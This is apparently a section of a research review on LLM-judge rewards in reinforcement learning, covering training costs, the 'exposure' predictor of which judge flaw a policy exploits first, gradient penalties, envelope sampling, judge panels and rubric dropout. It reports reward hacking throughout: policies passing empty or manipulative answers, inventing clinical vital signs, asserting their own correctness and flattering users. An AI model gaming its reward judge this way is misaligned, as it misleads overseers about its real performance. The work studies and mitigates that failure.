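
Judge failures can also start late. A model may exploit a simple rule almost immediately, as happened with the decision-only checker. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker accepting near misses was rewarding almost every response by about step 50. Models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the added judge biases, and refusals became dominant only after 700 or more. Batch sizes and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a few hundred steps without visible problems are weak evidence that a judge is safe.

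Better judges help. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. It is less clear whether a better judge removes the problem or only postpones it. In the 2022 curves and in the experiments with score-only judges, larger judges led to a later and higher peak. The strong rubric judge did better, since the share of new credits that were wrong didn't grow during the run, but 15% to 28% of them were still wrong, and each setting was run only once. A fixed metric can't be improved by scaling it up, so developers have to change its formula or its references.

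None of the experiments that used a model as the gold standard also trained a policy on exact match, token F1, ROUGE or BLEU, so they can't show how much better or worse a judge would have done than those metrics. The access-control study comes closest to that comparison. Its run with Claude Haiku ended at 0.865, well above the formulas that checked only recall or sufficiency. But Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula then calculated the score. This single run supports using a model to read and a rule to grade, but it provides little evidence about judges that decide the whole reward.

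## What judges cost, and tests of ways to limit their errors

Exact match, F1, ROUGE and BLEU cost almost nothing to compute, whereas using a model-based judge means paying a vendor or running extra hardware at every training step.

### The price of a training run

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, lists the price per million tokens of its two judges. GPT-4o mini, the training judge, costs $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, costs $3 for input and $15 for output.

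Two experiments give realistic run sizes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step, for a total of 76,800 responses. The science runs in *Rubric Dropout* sampled 16 responses to each of 29,418 prompts and went through the prompts about 1.3 times, for a total of about 612,000 responses.

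The token counts in this estimate are assumptions. A verdict on a short answer takes 600 input tokens and 10 output tokens, plus 500 more output tokens if the judge reasons first. Grading a long response against a rubric takes 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

| Run | Responses | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, verdict only | 76,800 | $7 | $150 |
| Short answers, with reasoning | 76,800 | $30 | $730 |
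| Long responses, with a rubric | 612,000 | $390 | $8,300 |

Even the largest bill is small compared with the cost of human grading. A person who spent one minute on each of the 612,000 responses would need 10,200 hours.

The cost of a judge also depends on how many criteria it grades per call. In *Rubric Dropout*, one call grades all the criteria, about 27 per prompt in the science data. A separate call for each criterion would send the question and the response about 27 times. If the question and response make up 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens in a single call, the total input would grow about 18-fold.

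A judge on the developer's own hardware has no price per token but uses memory and time. Lyu and colleagues fitted the policy, the software that generates responses, and the judge on one GPU, and their main runs took 4.8 hours on average. Calling the judge only when a rule rejects an answer, as the hybrid verifiers for mathematics do, reduces the delay. GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until every response in the group has a score, so one slow or failed call delays the whole group.

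### Repeatability, inspection and preparation

A fixed metric gives the same text the same score every time unless its software or settings change, but an LLM judge that samples its output may not. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, though small numerical differences between batches can still change a close verdict. This inconsistency is probably the less serious problem, because random errors mostly slow learning.

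A change of model version can do more damage. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026, with the same prompt and 471 mathematics problems. One model accepted a certain answer with no content on 84.7% of the problems, while the other accepted each of the 14 test answers on at most 1.5%. The two models differ in size and design as well as version, but a developer who swapped one for the other would be training on a very different reward. If a vendor withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the run, but developers can keep a copy of an open model.

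Anyone can recompute an F1 score by hand and see which words produced it. A rubric judge gives a verdict on each criterion, which at least shows which criteria raised or lowered the score. A learned reward model gives only a number, and an LLM judge's written explanation may not reflect the real reason for its verdict.

Fixed metrics need a reference for every training prompt, while judges can work without one. References still help when writing rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, against 32.0 for rubrics written without them. The references also need checking, since 62% of the database-query questions in one sample in their survey had annotation errors.

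### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

In the mathematics experiments, a policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it came from. Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call exposure. Let N be the number of responses per training step, s the share of them that follow some flawed pattern, and a the share of those that the judge accepts. Then

exposure = N × s × a

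With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time produces about 6 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses produces only about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

To test this, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers (19 in 174,760 responses), so they fine-tuned it on examples that included each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then sampled 4,000 responses per problem set to measure how often the fine-tuned policy wrote such answers. Finally, they trained it with GRPO, using the judge's verdict as the only reward and a hidden rule-based checker to identify wrong answers.

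The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns and arranged for the judge to accept the more frequent one less often. Exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

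It also accounts for the fine-tuned verifier. On hard problems, policies exploited that verifier in all three runs and exploited the original model in one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on these problems and nearly two-thirds on easier ones. GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 on the hard problems and 0.7 on the easier ones. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easier problems, which may explain part of the contrast.

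Blocking the predicted exploit doesn't solve the problem. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, and the rule delayed this by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

The audit takes little compute, since its 4,000 samples are about 5% of the responses in one run, but it covers only patterns that somebody has thought to test. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. All the evidence comes from one small policy with planted patterns, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps when patterns were not planted.

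### KL penalties and gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the KL penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the reward. Training maximises

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength. The argument is that many judge errors form narrow peaks, where a small change in formatting raises the score sharply although the quality is the same. Near a broad peak, small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, so the gradient is small. The penalty therefore steers training away from the narrow peaks.

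Computing it requires a second gradient, taken after a tiny trial step. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which adds little to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The paper tests the method on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. This small model saw the correct answer and gave each response a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the policies solved, with results from a rule-based reward for comparison:

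| Penalty | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

With no penalty, training against the judge nearly destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. Both penalties prevented this, and the gradient penalty worked better. But at both policy sizes, the rule-based reward with no penalty still beat the judge with the better penalty. When a rule can check the answers, regularisation gives little reason to use a small judge instead.

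The gradient also grew as the reward hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning that requires no gold standard. However, the paper acknowledges that the method may favour broad regions where the reward is wrong. For example, if a judge raises the score slightly for every added sentence, there may be no narrow peak to avoid. The results for the 0.5B policy average three runs, but those for the 1.5B policy come from one run each.

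### Putting expert labels where training leads

Another remedy is to correct the judge with a few expert labels before training. Choosing what to label is difficult because a random sample of ordinary responses will usually miss a rare error.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derive a bound that shows what the sample has to do. They compare the policy obtained from the corrected judge with the one that expert scores would have produced, measuring both by true quality minus the KL penalty. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the loss is at most

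C × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the kind of response sampled. C is the largest factor by which any policy that training might plausibly produce could make a response more frequent than it is in the sample. If such a policy might write a response 1,000 times more often than it appears in the sample, C is at least 1,000.

Their method, envelope sampling, keeps C as small as possible. The developer first optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge, then samples from that policy with extra weight on its less likely responses. Experts label these samples, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the original model against the corrected judge.

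In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and Qwen3-8B judged their completeness. The judge's rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians and labelled eight notes, and a related model rewrote the rubric in response. These are the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds:

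| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained policies clearly differ in quality, by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). But the better one barely improves on the untrained model, so envelope sampling did more here to prevent harm than to improve the notes.

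A second experiment isolates the effect of which answers are labelled. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the optimised policy exactly instead of training it. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

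The method first requires optimising against a judge known to be faulty, and its theory assumes that the judge is already fairly accurate. A language model rated the notes in place of physicians, so the clinical result also depends on that model.

### Several judges, or a few known answers

Averaging several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this on GSM8K in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, also acted as its own judge. It read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the responses filled with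 claims that they were correct.

They then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to low scores, so the panel was fairly strict, yet the policy still found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

A standard formula helps to explain why. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

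n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes. In this formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

Giving the judge known answers worked better than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The result is encouraging for tasks where somebody can verify a few answers, but it may not carry over to stronger exploits. Gupta and Joshi note that in the arithmetic experiments with planted keywords, an exact checker had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the keyword.

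### Retraining the judge during the run

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model at every step of training. The model scores a mathematical solution against the reference answer. At each step, the rule-based checker Math-Verify picks out a correct response from the policy, and a helper model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model is then trained to score the correct version higher.

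These are average scores on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

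Updating the reward model prevented a severe collapse. With the fixed model, rewards jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while the policy's accuracy fell. But the updated model was only half a point better than Math-Verify alone, a small gain for a method that requires training a second model and using a third to write wrong answers. The method also needs a reliable rule to supply the correct examples, so it doesn't extend to essays or medical advice.

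The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers stayed close to 89.7% throughout the run. The updates evidently protected the policy without noticeably improving the reward model on that test.

Developers can also train a judge on its known weaknesses beforehand. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found short strings that judges trained this way accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

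### Rubrics that change with the policy

The simplest way to vary a rubric is to leave out part of it. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and a habit that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

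Dropout, which removed half the rubric's criteria, raised Qwen3-8B's average gold score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones, mostly because the score declined more slowly. On science questions, it fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with dropout. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of this loss, but finding the peak requires a gold judge.

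Nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B model with dropout on medical questions, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another with the same settings, compared with 23.2 without dropout. A gain of two or three points could therefore be chance, but the seven-point gain on science is more convincing.

Other methods rewrite the criteria during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a second model to write rubrics alongside the policy, so the criteria become more demanding as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains its rubric writer on pairs of responses that the current rubric fails to separate. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require.

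*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such rubrics can react only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It instead simulates reward hacking and repairs the rubric before training. Neither approach removes the judge's own mistakes. The judge may still credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, and better wording helps only if it makes that mistake less likely.

### Who should grade the finished model

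The training judge is a poor choice for the final evaluation because training favors responses that it overrates. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run without dropout, the training judge credited 87.7% of the test criteria at step 600, while the gold judge credited 48.7%. For 41.5% of the criteria, only the training judge gave credit, and for 2.5%, only the gold judge did. A developer who chose a checkpoint by the training judge's scores would also have kept the last one, although the gold score had peaked at step 240.

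A stronger judge from another developer is affordable for this purpose because it grades far fewer responses. Grading 1,000 test responses every 20 steps of a 600-step run requires 30,000 gradings, which would cost about $400 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the token assumptions above. Using GPT-4o mini for the whole science run would cost roughly the same.

A judge from a different developer may still make the same errors, as the four-judge panel showed. Checks by people, or on tasks with exact answers, are more independent. The responses people check should come from the end of training, and a sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share that the judge wrongly accepts to within about five percentage points.

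Automated inspection may help in deciding where to look. Gupta and Joshi mention an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in the experiment that added biases to the judge, even though the agent had no access to the judge.

### What a report of a training run should disclose

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe the scorer in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors, and they propose a reporting protocol. Combined with the details that fixed metrics and LLM judges need, it would include:

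- The exact scorer. For a metric, this means the normalisation rules and the number and source of the references. For a judge, it means the model version, full prompt, temperature and treatment of unreadable verdicts. The method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.
- False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at both the start and the end of training.
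- A trusted score alongside the training reward, with results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. Reporting only the best can hide a collapse.
- The scorer used for the final test, described separately. The same training method has received different scores in different papers because their graders differed.
- The number of runs and the variation between them, with random rewards as a control.
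- Any audit of the reference answers, and the verdicts themselves, so that others can grade the same responses again.

Under the protocol, studies should also report results from more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and even random rewards can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores.
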